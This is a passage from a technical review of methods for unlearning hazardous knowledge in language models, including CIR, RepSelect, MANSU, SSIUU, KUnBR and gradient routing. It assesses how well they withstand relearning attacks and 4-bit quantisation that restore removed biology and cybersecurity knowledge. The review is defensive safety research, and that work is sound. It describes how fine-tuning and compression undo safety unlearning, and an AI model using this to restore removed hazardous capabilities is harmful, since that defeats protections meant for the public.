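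They tested MUDMAN on three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, trying to remove either the ability to write Python or knowledge of molecular biology. An automated search tried hundreds of settings per method, scored each run after a fixed amount of relearning, and rejected runs that did too much damage. In the biology test, for example, it rejected runs that lost more than one point on MMLU. They mainly compared MUDMAN with TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024), which, like MUDMAN, computes its unlearning gradient on an attacked copy of the model.

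MUDMAN did better than TAR in every test, by 40 percent according to the abstract. The paper does not define what this is a percentage of. The tests measured forget loss and accuracy on hazardous biology questions after relearning, so the figure presumably compares gains on those measures. The comparison used a simplified version of TAR that omitted the initial step of adding noise to the model's representations. Because relearning used the same kind of text as unlearning, a good score may mean only that the model relearned slowly. In a discussion of their progress report, MUDMAN's developers called the drop in biology accuracy underwhelming.

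### Removing what the forget texts have in common

Sondej and Yang's next method, CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), filters the two vectors that make up the update instead of the finished update:

1. Run the forget texts through the model and store the activations a and output gradients g of each MLP module.
2. Find the mean of each set of vectors and its principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most.
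3. On the next pass, remove from each a its components along the mean and the first 24 principal components. Do the same for each g with the first 36.
4. Build the update from the filtered vectors, and recompute the components after each pass over the data.

The method assumes that whatever many forget texts share is general knowledge, and that the rest is specific to single facts. To see the effect, suppose the activation for the French fact is a = (1, 7) and the common direction is v = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The component of a along v is 0.8 + 4.2 = 5, so the filter gives

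a′ = (1, 7) − 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−3, 4).

An update built from a changes the layer's output on another input b in proportion to a·b. If the activation for the Spanish fact is (4, 3), the unfiltered update has an effect of 50 on the French fact and 25 on the Spanish one. The filtered update has an effect of 25 on the French fact and −12 + 12 = 0 on the Spanish one. Doubling the step raises the effect on the French fact back to 50, while the effect on the Spanish one stays at 0.

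In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned hazardous facts from WMDP. The attack then retrained the model for 100 epochs on 80 percent of the facts, and it was tested on the other 20 percent. The strongest competing method was Circuit Breakers, published by Zou and colleagues in 2024, which pushes the model's internal states on forget texts away from their original direction. According to the abstract of a workshop version of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 30 times as much as Circuit Breakers for biology and 6 times as much for cybersecurity. In the full paper, these ratios are 80 and 30.

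These are ratios of two drops in accuracy, and they vary so much because the rival's drop is close to zero. If CIR lowered accuracy by 24 points, for example, a drop of 0.8 points for the rival would give a ratio of 30, and a drop of 0.3 points would give 80. The test sets were also small, with about 22 biology and 33 cybersecurity questions. According to the abstracts, CIR also did 30 times less damage to general performance, but Sondej and Yang set this ratio themselves by stopping CIR when its loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1 percent and allowing the rivals a rise of 3 percent. They used the higher limit because none of the rivals achieved much at the lower one. The exact multiples therefore mean little, but the results are strong evidence that CIR forgets more than its rivals for the same damage.

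Sondej and Yang also claim that forgetting lasts if it happens before the damage reaches 0.1 percent. In 50 runs with variants of CIR, retraining restored accuracy to no higher than its level when the damage reached that threshold. They found the threshold by trial and error, choosing the highest value for which this held, so it needs testing on new runs.

### RepSelect: filtering the weight gradient

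*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) applies the same idea to the weight gradient, so it doesn't need to store activations. It first trains a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch to bring out the unwanted behaviour. With the adapter switched on, it sums the gradient-ascent gradients over the whole forget set. A singular value decomposition then splits the sum into directions, each with a strength λᵢ. RepSelect weakens the 512 strongest directions, removes the adapter, and updates the model in a single step.

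It multiplies each of these directions by λ_min/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the direction's strength and λ_min is the smallest of the 512 strengths. It does this once for the input side of the matrix and once for the output side, so a direction of strength λᵢ ends up with strength λ_min²/λᵢ. For example, strengths of 10, 5 and 1 become 0.1, 0.2 and 1, which reverses their order.

The experiments covered three models and five datasets, two of which tested tendencies (sycophancy and cruelty to animals) instead of knowledge. Every method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by the same small amount. The attack retrained the model on similar material that did not overlap with the test. After the attack, the average probability of the answer tokens had fallen 4 to 40 times as much with RepSelect as with the best of five other methods, with a median of 10.

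One of the 15 comparisons, biology on Llama 3.1 8B, shows where the advantage comes from:

| Model | Answer probability before relearning (%) | After relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| NPO | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| RepSelect | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Before relearning, RepSelect was 14.0 points below the original model and NPO was 2.3 points below. Relearning reduced these gaps to 13.0 and 2.0 points, so both methods kept about nine-tenths of their effect. RepSelect's final gap was 6.5 times NPO's because NPO had removed very little to begin with. For knowledge, the filter's main benefit was therefore precision, since the model forgot far more for the same damage.

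The results on cruelty are better evidence that filtering makes forgetting last. Some competing methods matched RepSelect before the attack but lost nearly all of their effect during it. After the attack, RepSelect still lowered the probability of each token by 13 percent, which reduces the probability of a 50-token answer to 0.1 percent of its original value. But a cruel tendency can appear in many other answers, so making one answer unlikely doesn't show that the tendency is gone.

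Sondej, Yang and Mahdi explain these results by the directions in which each method updates the model. In a 3-billion-parameter model, they examined the 400 directions in which the forget texts' activations vary most. Four of the rival methods put 25 to 41 percent of their update, measured by squared size, into the 50 strongest directions, and a fine-tuning attacker put in 17 to 27 percent. RepSelect put in 11 or 12 percent. An even spread would give 12.5 percent, so on this model RepSelect updated the strongest directions about as much as the rest, rather than avoiding them.

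Their claim that the strongest directions are not specific to the forget set is less convincing, because in relative terms these directions are more specific to it than weaker ones. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the top ten directions contained 19.3 percent of the variation in the forget texts and 4.5 percent of that in the retain texts, a ratio of 4.3. For directions 300 to 400, the ratio was only 1.4.

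Weakening them can still help, because the damage along them is larger in absolute terms. Suppose that moving along either of two directions helps forgetting equally, and that the damage is half the squared movement, multiplied by 16 in the first direction. A step of (1, 1) then improves forgetting by 2 and does 8.5 units of damage. A step of (0.25, 4) does the same damage but improves forgetting by 4.25. We get this better step by dividing each movement in the first step by its damage factor, 16 or 1, and then multiplying both by 4. The variant of RepSelect that its developers now recommend approximates this rule by measuring the strength of each direction on the retain set and dividing by the squared singular values. In a Qwen model trained to forget facts about famous people, measuring strength on the retain set instead of the forget set, while dividing by the squared values in both cases,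 lowered the answer probability after relearning from 37.5 to 23.8 percent.

### What the filters contribute on their own

All three methods combine a filter with other changes, so the ablations, in which the developers switched off one component at a time, are more informative than the comparisons with other methods.

Switching off disruption masking in MUDMAN made a large difference, and masking accounted for most of the gain over TAR. Meta-learning and normalisation usually helped. Normalisation can have a large effect even though it has nothing to do with selectivity and only keeps the steps from shrinking late in training. On the smallest model, with masking on throughout, it raised the forget loss after relearning from 4.80 to 8.51. In a side experiment on cruelty, meta-learning did not help, and changing the forgetting loss had a larger effect than masking. Sondej and colleagues report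 no control that blocks the same share of weights at random.

CIR's ablation is the most useful for comparing where a model is changed with how, because it varies the filter, the loss and the layers. One loss, from Circuit Breakers, acts on the running total that each layer adds to. Sondej and Yang's loss acts directly on the MLP outputs and penalises their dot product with the original outputs. The table gives percentage accuracy on cybersecurity questions after the attack, so lower is better.

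| Method | Layers 0–6 | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 | 24–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers loss, no filter | 55.2 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| Circuit Breakers loss, CIR filter | 51.0 | 43.7 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 51.4 |
| MLP loss, CIR filter | 47.4 | 37.4 | 44.5 | 48.2 | 41.0 |

Averaged over the layers, adding the filter lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, and then changing the loss lowered it by another 6.6. The choice of layers changed accuracy by only 2 points without the filter, but by 9 to 11 points with it. Location may therefore matter little as long as the update consists mostly of shared directions. The table comes from a hyperparameter search without error margins, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

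RepSelect's ablations support the filter most clearly. Without the filter, the same gradient-ascent step failed to unlearn within the damage limit. Restricting the update to weaker directions generally produced more forgetting and less recovery. For cruelty in a Qwen model, updating stronger directions produced more forgetting at first, but the attack reversed more of it. Removing the LoRA adapter, a simple form of meta-learning, made no difference on the WMDP datasets but reduced the gain by 14 to 66 percent on the other three datasets.

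### Changing only the optimiser or the sharpness

Robustness can also change when neither the mask nor the forgetting objective does. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, varied the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Their most unusual choice was a zeroth-order optimiser, which estimates the gradient from values of the loss alone:

estimated gradient = average of u × [L(θ + μu) − L(θ − μu)] / (2μ)

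Here u is a random direction and μ is a small distance. On average, the estimate follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, the mean of L over small random changes to the weights. A model that does well on the smoothed loss should be less affected by such changes.

After 100 steps of relearning on the Harry Potter books from MUSE, models unlearned with this optimiser remembered the least, with both gradient difference and NPO, but they had also forgotten less before relearning and had lost the most knowledge from the retain set. Optimisers that use just the sign of each gradient entry only occasionally resisted relearning better than Adam, the standard choice. A hybrid that alternated Adam with zeroth-order steps forgot at least as well as Adam and resisted relearning better.

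The optimiser's effect on general ability depended on the objective. After unlearning hazardous biology with RMU, the average score on three general benchmarks was 53.4 with Adam, 48.9 with the hybrid and 41.5 with the zeroth-order optimiser. With NPO the order reversed, with Adam at 33.1, the hybrid at 35.9 and the zeroth-order optimiser at 41.1. The zeroth-order and hybrid runs took 400 steps, while the others took 150, and used a different range of learning rates, so these settings may explain some of the difference in robustness.

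Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) prepares for changes to the weights more deliberately. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the forget loss with its worst value within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

L_SAM(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) ≈ L_forget(θ) + ρ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖

The worst change δ represents a relearning attack, and the approximation shows that SAM penalises steep slopes. On a 7-billion-parameter model, NPO alone and NPO with SAM both reduced accuracy on hazardous biology to 26 percent. After one epoch of relearning on 20 forget examples, accuracy rose to 43 percent with NPO alone and 30 percent with SAM. After three epochs, the figures were 63 and 41 percent. Four other ways of smoothing the loss also helped, though less. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies SAM to models that handle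 images and text, for the same purpose.

The benefit did not carry over to the RepSelect experiments. Under the limit on damage, answer probability after relearning was 15.6 percent for NPO with SAM, slightly worse than the 14.8 percent for plain NPO. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi reused the settings they tuned for plain NPO, which may have put SAM at a disadvantage. The two tests also allowed very different amounts of damage. In Fan, Jia and colleagues' experiments, the NPO models scored 41 to 46 percent on MMLU, compared with 57 percent for RMU. SAM may make forgetting more durable when unlearning does a lot of damage, without making more forgetting possible when damage is kept low.

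### Is a filter a place or a method?

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi present RepSelect as evidence that where an edit is written decides whether it lasts. Their "where" is a direction in the space of activations and gradients, however, and not a set of parameters. CIR and RepSelect let nearly every weight in the MLP matrices they train change, so by the usual definition they do not localise anything. Both fit a more general form of the update step,

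new θ = θ − η F(∇L),

where F is a filter on the gradient. An ordinary mask is the special case that multiplies each entry by zero or one. Disruption masking also takes this form, but it chooses the entries anew at every step, by their predicted effect on the retain set and not by what they store. The recommended version of RepSelect amounts to an approximate second-order optimiser, since it rescales the step by an estimate of the retain loss's curvature. The filters are therefore better understood as part of the algorithm.

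In the model with three weights, the forget gradient points along (1, 1, 1). Projecting out b, the only weight that affects the retain input, leaves (1, 0, 1). Training in that direction ends where training without a mask did, and the model still returns ½ on the untested input. The filter fully protects the retain set but does not distinguish the weight that stores the knowledge from one that merely cancels it, so an update can be selective without being well localised.

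Asking where or how to change a model therefore leaves out a third choice, the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into a change of the weights. This rule may also explain some of the disappointing results with masks. Selecting different value vectors changes which weights are updated, but their gradients still consist largely of directions that many facts share. The CIR ablation fits this explanation, because the choice of layers mattered only after the filter had removed those directions.

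All three filters have so far been tested only on knowledge and behaviour learned in ordinary training. Applying them to LACUNA's models with an oracle mask, a random mask and no mask would show whether the filtered updates change the planted weights, and whether a good mask still helps once the direction is right.

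## Do small, narrow changes last?

An update can be narrow by changing few weights, by changing each weight only slightly, or by moving the weights only in directions specific to the forget set. CIR and RepSelect are narrow only in direction. All three kinds of narrowness are meant to make the change precise, but a precise change may not last.

### The case for a trade-off and the case against it

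A model may hold a fact in several places. A narrow change can miss some of them, or keep the model from stating the fact without removing it. A broad change reaches more copies but damages other knowledge that shares the same weights. On this view, developers have to give up some precision to get robust removal.

The opposing argument is that broad changes are more fragile. Damage to shared features raises the loss on ordinary text, so further training on such text repairs those features. Suppose, for example, that a model's score for a capital city is g × f, where g is its general ability to answer questions about capitals and f is the strength of its link between one country and its capital. All values start at 1.

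| Change | France | Spain | France after training on Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f = 0 for France | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting g to 0 removes every capital, and training on Spain alone then brings France's back. Setting France's own link to 0 is more precise and more durable.

If the model instead holds France's link in two copies, the score is g × (f₁ + f₂), with f₁ = f₂ = ½. If a mask lets only f₁ change, the score reaches zero only when f₁ = −½, which cancels f₂ but leaves it intact. Returning f₁ to 0 then restores half of the original score. A change can affect only the right fact and still be fragile because it covers too few of the places where the model stores that fact.

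*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives limited support for the trade-off. It compares 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained to forget hazardous knowledge from WMDP. Versions made with RMU had changed a great deal on the target material and little on general material, and they regained 27 to 30 percentage points of accuracy in a relearning test. Versions that had changed a great deal on general material regained little, but only because their general abilities had collapsed. Across all 11, target-specific change correlated with the accuracy regained (0.65). This correlation partly reflects how much each version had forgotten, because some had barely changed and so had little to regain.

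*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect narrow changes to last longer. It shows that the number of relearning steps needed to reverse a change along a direction is proportional to 1/σ², where σ measures how widely the model's internal states vary in that direction. If they vary ten times as widely along one direction as along another, relearning reverses a change along the first in a hundredth of the steps. The directions with the widest variation are also the ones that many facts share. The proof assumes that training is approximately linear and that the attacker's texts resemble the forget set. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise predicts robustness from how much an update concentrates on the forget set rather than the retain set, and not from the update's total size.

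### Rounding as a test

Developers often compress a finished model by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values (16 values at 4 bits per weight). *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantisation alone can restore removed knowledge, in one example to about 89 percent of its original level. The usual explanation is that the retain term keeps the weight changes small, so rounding undoes them. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the gap between permitted values as the largest weight divided by 2^(N−1) for N bits, so the gap is 16 times as large with 4 bits as with 8.

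Let Δ be the rounding step. A weight in the middle of its rounding interval must move Δ/2 to reach the edge, so rounding often undoes smaller moves. If an update with L2 norm B is spread evenly over k weights, each weight moves by B/√k. The table uses Δ = 0.01 and B = 0.5, and its last column assumes the weights start at random points within their intervals.

| Weights changed (k) | Move per weight | Move divided by Δ/2 | Weights that round to a new value |
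|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0158 | 3.2 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 5% |

Concentrating the change on fewer weights helps more of it survive rounding. In Llama 3.2 1B, *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that edits to selected layers changed the weights' rounded values more often than edits spread over the whole model.

Rounding still preserves the broad update's average movement, though it adds a good deal of noise. The 50,000 weights that round differently each move by 0.01, which gives the same total as 1,000,000 weights each moving by 0.0005. Much of the forgetting should remain if it comes from many small changes that push the same way, but the noise may disrupt it if it depends on a delicate balance between weights. So the small size of the changes doesn't by itself explain why knowledge returns.

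### Making every change large enough

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, do blame small moves. They derive a limit on how far each of k weights can move if the retain loss may rise by at most ε:

|Δθ| ≤ √(2ε / (kF))

F is the average importance of those weights to the retain set, measured by the diagonal Fisher score. With all 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, ε = 0.02 and F = 1, the limit is about 0.000002, roughly 1/380 of the 0.00084 they consider necessary to survive 4-bit rounding. An update could reach that size only if it changed about 57,000 weights or fewer. They call this the sparsity–permanence trade-off. For a given amount of damage, changes large enough to last must be confined to very few weights, so in this sense narrowness makes removal more durable.

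Their method, MANSU, works in three stages:

1. It ranks MLP layers with a form of attribution patching and selects five.
2. It trains those layers with gradient ascent and a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set, while blocking changes to the weights most important to that set.
3. It enlarges every change smaller than 0.00084 to that size (the magnitude floor).

MANSU changes 3.2 percent of the weights, about 4,500 times as many as the formula allows. If F were 1, as assumed, moving that many weights by 0.00084 should raise the retain loss by about 90, but the model lost only 3 points on MMLU. F must be far lower for these weights, so the formula greatly understates how far they can move.

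The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B after unlearning hazardous biology. The last four rows each show MANSU with one part changed, and their 4-bit figures are calculated from the reported gaps.

| Method | Forget set, 16-bit | Forget set, 4-bit | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | – | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| Gradient ascent, three layers | 54.7 | 57.3 | 48.3 |
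| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |
| MANSU without the floor | 51.3 | 50.5 | 47.1 |
| MANSU, five random layers | 50.0 | 47.6 | 47.0 |
| MANSU, five lowest-ranked layers | 55.1 | 57.9 | 45.1 |
| Floor applied to the whole model | 69.7 | 71.0 | 44.3 |

Gradient ascent on all weights is the best test of the explanation, because its typical change was only 1/828 of the size supposedly needed. If rounding had undone such changes, accuracy would have returned to nearly 76 percent. Instead, it rose by 5 points, so about nine-tenths of the forgetting survived, which is consistent with the calculation with a million weights. NPO, which used no floor, almost matched MANSU on every measure.

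MANSU forgot more with the floor than without it, but compression did not restore the knowledge in either case. Its MMLU score was also 10 points higher with the floor. That is hard to explain for a step that only enlarges changes, so the two versions may differ in some other way. The evidence for the ranking of layers is better, because the selected layers did better than five random layers on both forgetting and MMLU, though Sadhu and colleagues tested only one random set.

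The floor does not guarantee that a change survives compression either. It is about 70 percent of the narrowest gap between the permitted values, and larger weights have wider gaps. The floor also accounts for most of the final update's size, because 30 training steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 can move a weight by only about 0.00003. According to the paper, the test has 100 questions, so MANSU's 4-point drop under compression would be four answers. However, figures such as 76.3 percent imply a larger test.

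The claim that no earlier method combined substantial forgetting with resistance to compression is also too strong. *KUDA* (2026), published three months earlier, preserved its forgetting on MUSE and WMDP after compression to 4 bits, with some loss of general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) later reported similar results on MUSE. After compression, three of its four scores for remembered text were lower than the retrained reference model's, and the fourth was about one point higher.

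Another option is to change the loss. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, require the logits on forget examples to differ from the original model's by at least half a rounding step, and report that the forgetting then survives 4-bit compression. This margin gives no exact guarantee, because it applies to the model's outputs, while compression rounds its weights.

Surviving compression is weaker evidence that a change lasts than surviving relearning, because rounding does not push a model towards the old answers. Sadhu and colleagues ran no relearning test. They show that the selected layers' influence on the answers changed more with MANSU than when random layers were trained, but MANSU had trained exactly those selected layers.

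### Neurons that hide an answer

The inhibitors that Yang and colleagues found in *Erase or Hide?* are a direct example of a change that blocks knowledge. Yang and colleagues call them "spurious unlearning neurons" and find them by scoring each neuron's influence on the unwanted answer. The score is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. It is positive for neurons that support the answer and negative for those that oppose it.

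With gradient difference, support fell only in the last layers. The new opposition appeared mainly in the query and key parts of the attention layers, which determine how much one position in the text draws on another. The model had apparently learned to cut the connection to a fact it still stored.

Their remedy, SSIUU, lets every weight change but adds a term to the gradient difference loss that penalizes changes in the influence of neurons that oppose the answer. Training can then lower the loss mainly by weakening support for the answer, and it did so across many parts of the network. The table shows percent accuracy on questions about celebrities for two 3-billion-parameter models. The relearning columns cover forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data. Alpaca is a general instruction dataset unrelated to the forget set.

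| Model and method | Retained facts | Relearning on 10% of the forget set | Relearning on 30% | Training on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 81.0 | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| Llama, NPO | 77.6 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Llama, SSIUU | 84.7 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 62.1 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen, NPO | 72.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen, SSIUU | 75.9 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

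SSIUU did best in every column, but the low scores are hard to interpret without comparing them with chance. The questions have three options, and Yang and colleagues tested only those that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. A model that had lost the facts and guessed after retraining would get about a third right. Gradient difference on Llama scored clearly above that after relearning, which is good evidence of hidden knowledge, but its 33 percent after training on Alpaca could be the result of guessing. SSIUU's scores are below chance, so its models may have kept a learned preference for wrong answers.

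TOFU avoids this problem because the model writes its own answers. After relearning on a tenth of the forget set, word overlap with the correct answers rose from 19 to 45 percent with gradient difference and from 18 to 32 percent with SSIUU. After training on Alpaca, overlap was 21 percent with both methods. SSIUU's penalty therefore made forgetting hold up better under direct relearning but not under unrelated training.

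Yang and colleagues also used the model's output embeddings to decode its intermediate states. In the later layers of the Llama model unlearned with gradient difference, the correct celebrity answer ranked above a wrong one only about 20 percent of the time. With SSIUU, it did so close to 50 percent of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Consistently ranking the right answer lower requires information about which answer is right, so this supports their view that gradient difference hides facts. Both methods use the same forgetting and retain terms and no mask, so the difference in results comes from an addition to the loss.

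### Why changing the last layers falls short

If part of a network can block an answer, the forgetting loss falls and the other layers have less reason to change. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, call the blocking parts cover layers. Their method, KUnBR, trains other parts of the model without that cover:

1. It unlearns with gradient difference on the whole model as a warm-up.
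2. It divides the layers into eight blocks and ranks the blocks by the size of their gradients on the forget set.
3. It inserts a selected block into the original model, freezes everything else, and unlearns again. It then returns the block to the unlearned model and repeats this with the next one.

The original model contains no cover layers, so the inserted block has to produce the forgetting itself. The ranking excludes the block with the last two layers. These layers had very large gradients, but Guo, Wen and colleagues attribute this to the layers' role in producing the output rather than to stored knowledge. When the researchers re-inserted only blocks near the output, accuracy on the forget set hardly fell.

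KUnBR was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using Deeb and Roger's design, in which the model is retrained on some of the forgotten facts and tested on others. Gradient difference is the same procedure as KUnBR but without re-insertion. The figures are percentages, and guessing would give 25%.

| Facts | Original | Gradient difference: unlearned | Gradient difference: relearned | KUnBR: unlearned | KUnBR: relearned |
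|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 65.6 | 30.5 | 62.4 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Years of events | 63.2 | 25.9 | 68.3 | 25.9 | 36.0 |
| Invented birthdays | 99.3 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 36.9 | 43.9 |

Both methods started from almost the same level of forgetting on WMDP and the years of events, so the difference after relearning is strong evidence that re-insertion makes removal last. The method with the extra stage took no longer (17 minutes against 20 on the years of events). The warm-up also mattered, because without it accuracy on WMDP returned to 56.6 percent.

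The evidence on where to train is weaker. KUnBR selects six of the seven eligible blocks, so its ranking excludes only one. The comparison with blocks near the output measured forgetting but not relearning. Training those blocks was not enough to remove the knowledge, so there was too little forgetting to test whether it would last. On the second model, Zephyr 7B, KUnBR still held accuracy on the years of events to 28.5 percent after relearning, but accuracy on WMDP returned to 42.7 percent, compared with 52.2 percent for gradient difference.

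### Delaying relearning

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure durability by how long relearning takes. Their score is the area between the error during relearning and the lowest error the model can reach:

delay = ∫ (error at time t − lowest error) dt

The score is the total error over 100 epochs. In one comparison of image classifiers, the retrained reference scored 44.9, random labelling scored 30.8, and a model that had only trained further on the retain set scored 4.3.

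They prove that, for relearning by gradient descent,

delay ≤ (λ_max / λ_min) × (starting loss − lowest loss),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss on the forget set at the start of relearning. The proof requires a convex loss with a smallest curvature above zero, a step size of 1/λ_max at each step, and a ratio of curvatures that never rises during training. The loss of a deep network is not convex, and its curvature can be zero or negative in some directions, which makes the ratio infinite or meaningless.

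Even under these assumptions, the theorem gives only an upper limit on how long relearning takes, so relearning can still be fast. Take the loss ½(100x² + y²), whose curvatures are 100 and 1. The points (0.2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a loss of 2, so the theorem gives the same upper limit of 200 for both. With a step size of 1/100, gradient descent reaches zero loss from the first point in one step. From the second point, y shrinks by only 1 percent per step, and the loss summed over all steps is about 100. A change along a steep direction is easy to repair even though the limit is the same, so raising the limit does not ensure slower relearning.

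Tran and Woo use the theorem to derive a broad unlearning method, which mixes a little random noise into every weight at each step while training on the retain set. The method can also include gradient ascent on the forget set. For two of the datasets, they keep 99.99 percent of each weight per step, so 10,000 steps would leave only 37 percent of the original weight if training did not restore it.

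On a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, with 30 percent of the images removed, the noise version differed from the retrained reference by an average of 2.4 percentage points across accuracy and privacy measures. Four other methods differed by 5.0 to 11.5 points. The noise version also delayed relearning longer than most of them. SalUn delayed relearning too, but its accuracy on the retained images fell to 57 percent, compared with 93 percent for the reference. SalUn used a different optimiser and learning rate from random labelling, so this result is not a fair test of its mask.

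When Tran and Woo removed nudity from the image generator Stable Diffusion, adding noise to an existing method cut the share of nude images from 41 to 22 percent. But the advantage disappeared with Adam as the relearning optimiser, and the delay score fell slightly, from 538 to 524. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight, which probably offsets much of the uneven curvature that the method is meant to create.

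*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) distinguishes guarantees against one specified attack from guarantees against a family of attacks, including attacks that use momentum or adaptive step sizes. A theorem about plain gradient descent could provide only the first kind of guarantee. An attacker can also search for a better learning rate. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that, with a wide enough search, none of the established unlearning methods it tested could prevent a model from relearning hazardous biology.

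### Few weights, small steps or specific directions

Changing few weights neither ensures durability nor rules it out. Durability varied irregularly when Guo, Wen and colleagues changed the number of blocks in KUnBR and the share of them that they trained, using the facts about years. The table gives accuracy after relearning, in percent.

| Blocks in the model | A quarter trained | Half trained | Three quarters trained |
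|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.9 | 45.6 | 25.9 |
| 8 | 44.9 | 30.4 | 31.6 |
| 16 | 24.7 | 50.0 | 15.2 |
| 32 | 23.4 | 50.0 | 29.1 |

Training a quarter of the blocks kept accuracy near chance in three of the four cases, while training half of them usually did worse. Two of the results for three quarters are suspect because accuracy fell after relearning, from 39 and 54 percent, which suggests an unstable or damaged model. Training only a small set of weights is risky when those weights can block an answer but cannot change the stored copies, as with f₁ in the example. Edits to the layers that look up facts lasted better than edits guided by causal tracing, but only about as well as training the whole model.

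Small update steps make a change more vulnerable to rounding, but much less than the usual explanation implies. Gradient ascent kept most of its effect even though its changes were hundreds of times smaller than the rounding step. Larger update steps may still be worthwhile for a model that developers intend to compress, but these experiments don't show that they prevent relearning.

The case that narrow changes last is strongest for changes that are narrow in direction. Theory and the results of CIR and RepSelect agree that changes confined to what is specific to the forget set leave ordinary training little to repair. However, being specific is not enough to make a change last if it works by adding inhibitors. The changes most likely to last are specific in direction but reach every place that supports the answer, which may require changing many weights.

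## Deciding during training where knowledge will be stored

In an ordinarily trained model, nobody knows every place that an update would have to change to remove a fact permanently. Developers who still control the training run can avoid searching for these places by reserving some parameters for the unwanted knowledge, steering it into them during training, and deleting them afterwards. LACUNA uses similar masked training, but only to make models for testing unlearning methods.

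### Routing gradients by type of text

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced this approach. In its simplest form, the update step is the usual one, except that the mask depends on the training example z:

new θ = θ − η (m(z) ⊙ ∇L(z))

The loss is still the ordinary one for predicting the next word, so the method controls where the model learns without changing the objective.

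To prepare a model for unlearning, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to a few layers before training. When the model trains on chosen words in the forget texts, they lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that mainly the new neurons learn. After training, they delete the new neurons and train for a few steps on retain texts to repair the damage. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model and a corpus of children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the corpus. When only some of the forget stories had labels, the method worked better than leaving the labelled ones out of training.

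Another of their experiments suggests why missing labels do less harm here. They trained a 303-million-parameter model so that the word "California" could update only one dimension of the hidden state in layers 6 to 18. Afterwards, the words most aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had routed none of these words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

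Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | During the forward pass | Gradients set to zero | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | Whole model active | All but the reserved ones | Reserved only |
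| Labelled as retain | Reserved parameters switched off | None | All others |
| Unlabelled | Whole model active | None | All |

The reserved parameters are switched off during training on labelled retain texts, so they receive no gradient and learn nothing from those texts. This also trains the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, with no forgetting loss or further training.

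The original version blocks the gradient at the neurons' activations, which also changes the gradients of everything before them. It leaves some layers unmasked, and even in masked layers, the weights that carry the neurons' output onward can still learn from forget texts. SGTM lets the gradient flow normally and discards the unwanted parameter updates at the end. In an experiment on Wikipedia, the original version ended training at roughly the level that a model trained on filtered data reached after a fifth of its training. Another variant, close to the one in *Memorization Sinks*, masked only the first matrix of each MLP layer. It kept more general knowledge than SGTM but had a worse balance of forgetting and retention.

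### Why unlabelled text updates the reserved parameters

Viewing an MLP layer as a memory offers an explanation for absorption. If the layer's output is Σ sᵢ vᵢ and the gradient at that output is g, the gradient for each value vector vᵢ is sᵢ g. Suppose labelled Spanish texts have taught a reserved neuron to respond to Spanish with a coefficient of 2, while an ordinary neuron responds with 0.1. Any further Spanish sentence, labelled or not, then updates the reserved neuron's value vector 20 times as much as the ordinary neuron's. The reserved neurons may also already predict the sentence well, which leaves the other neurons less to learn from it.

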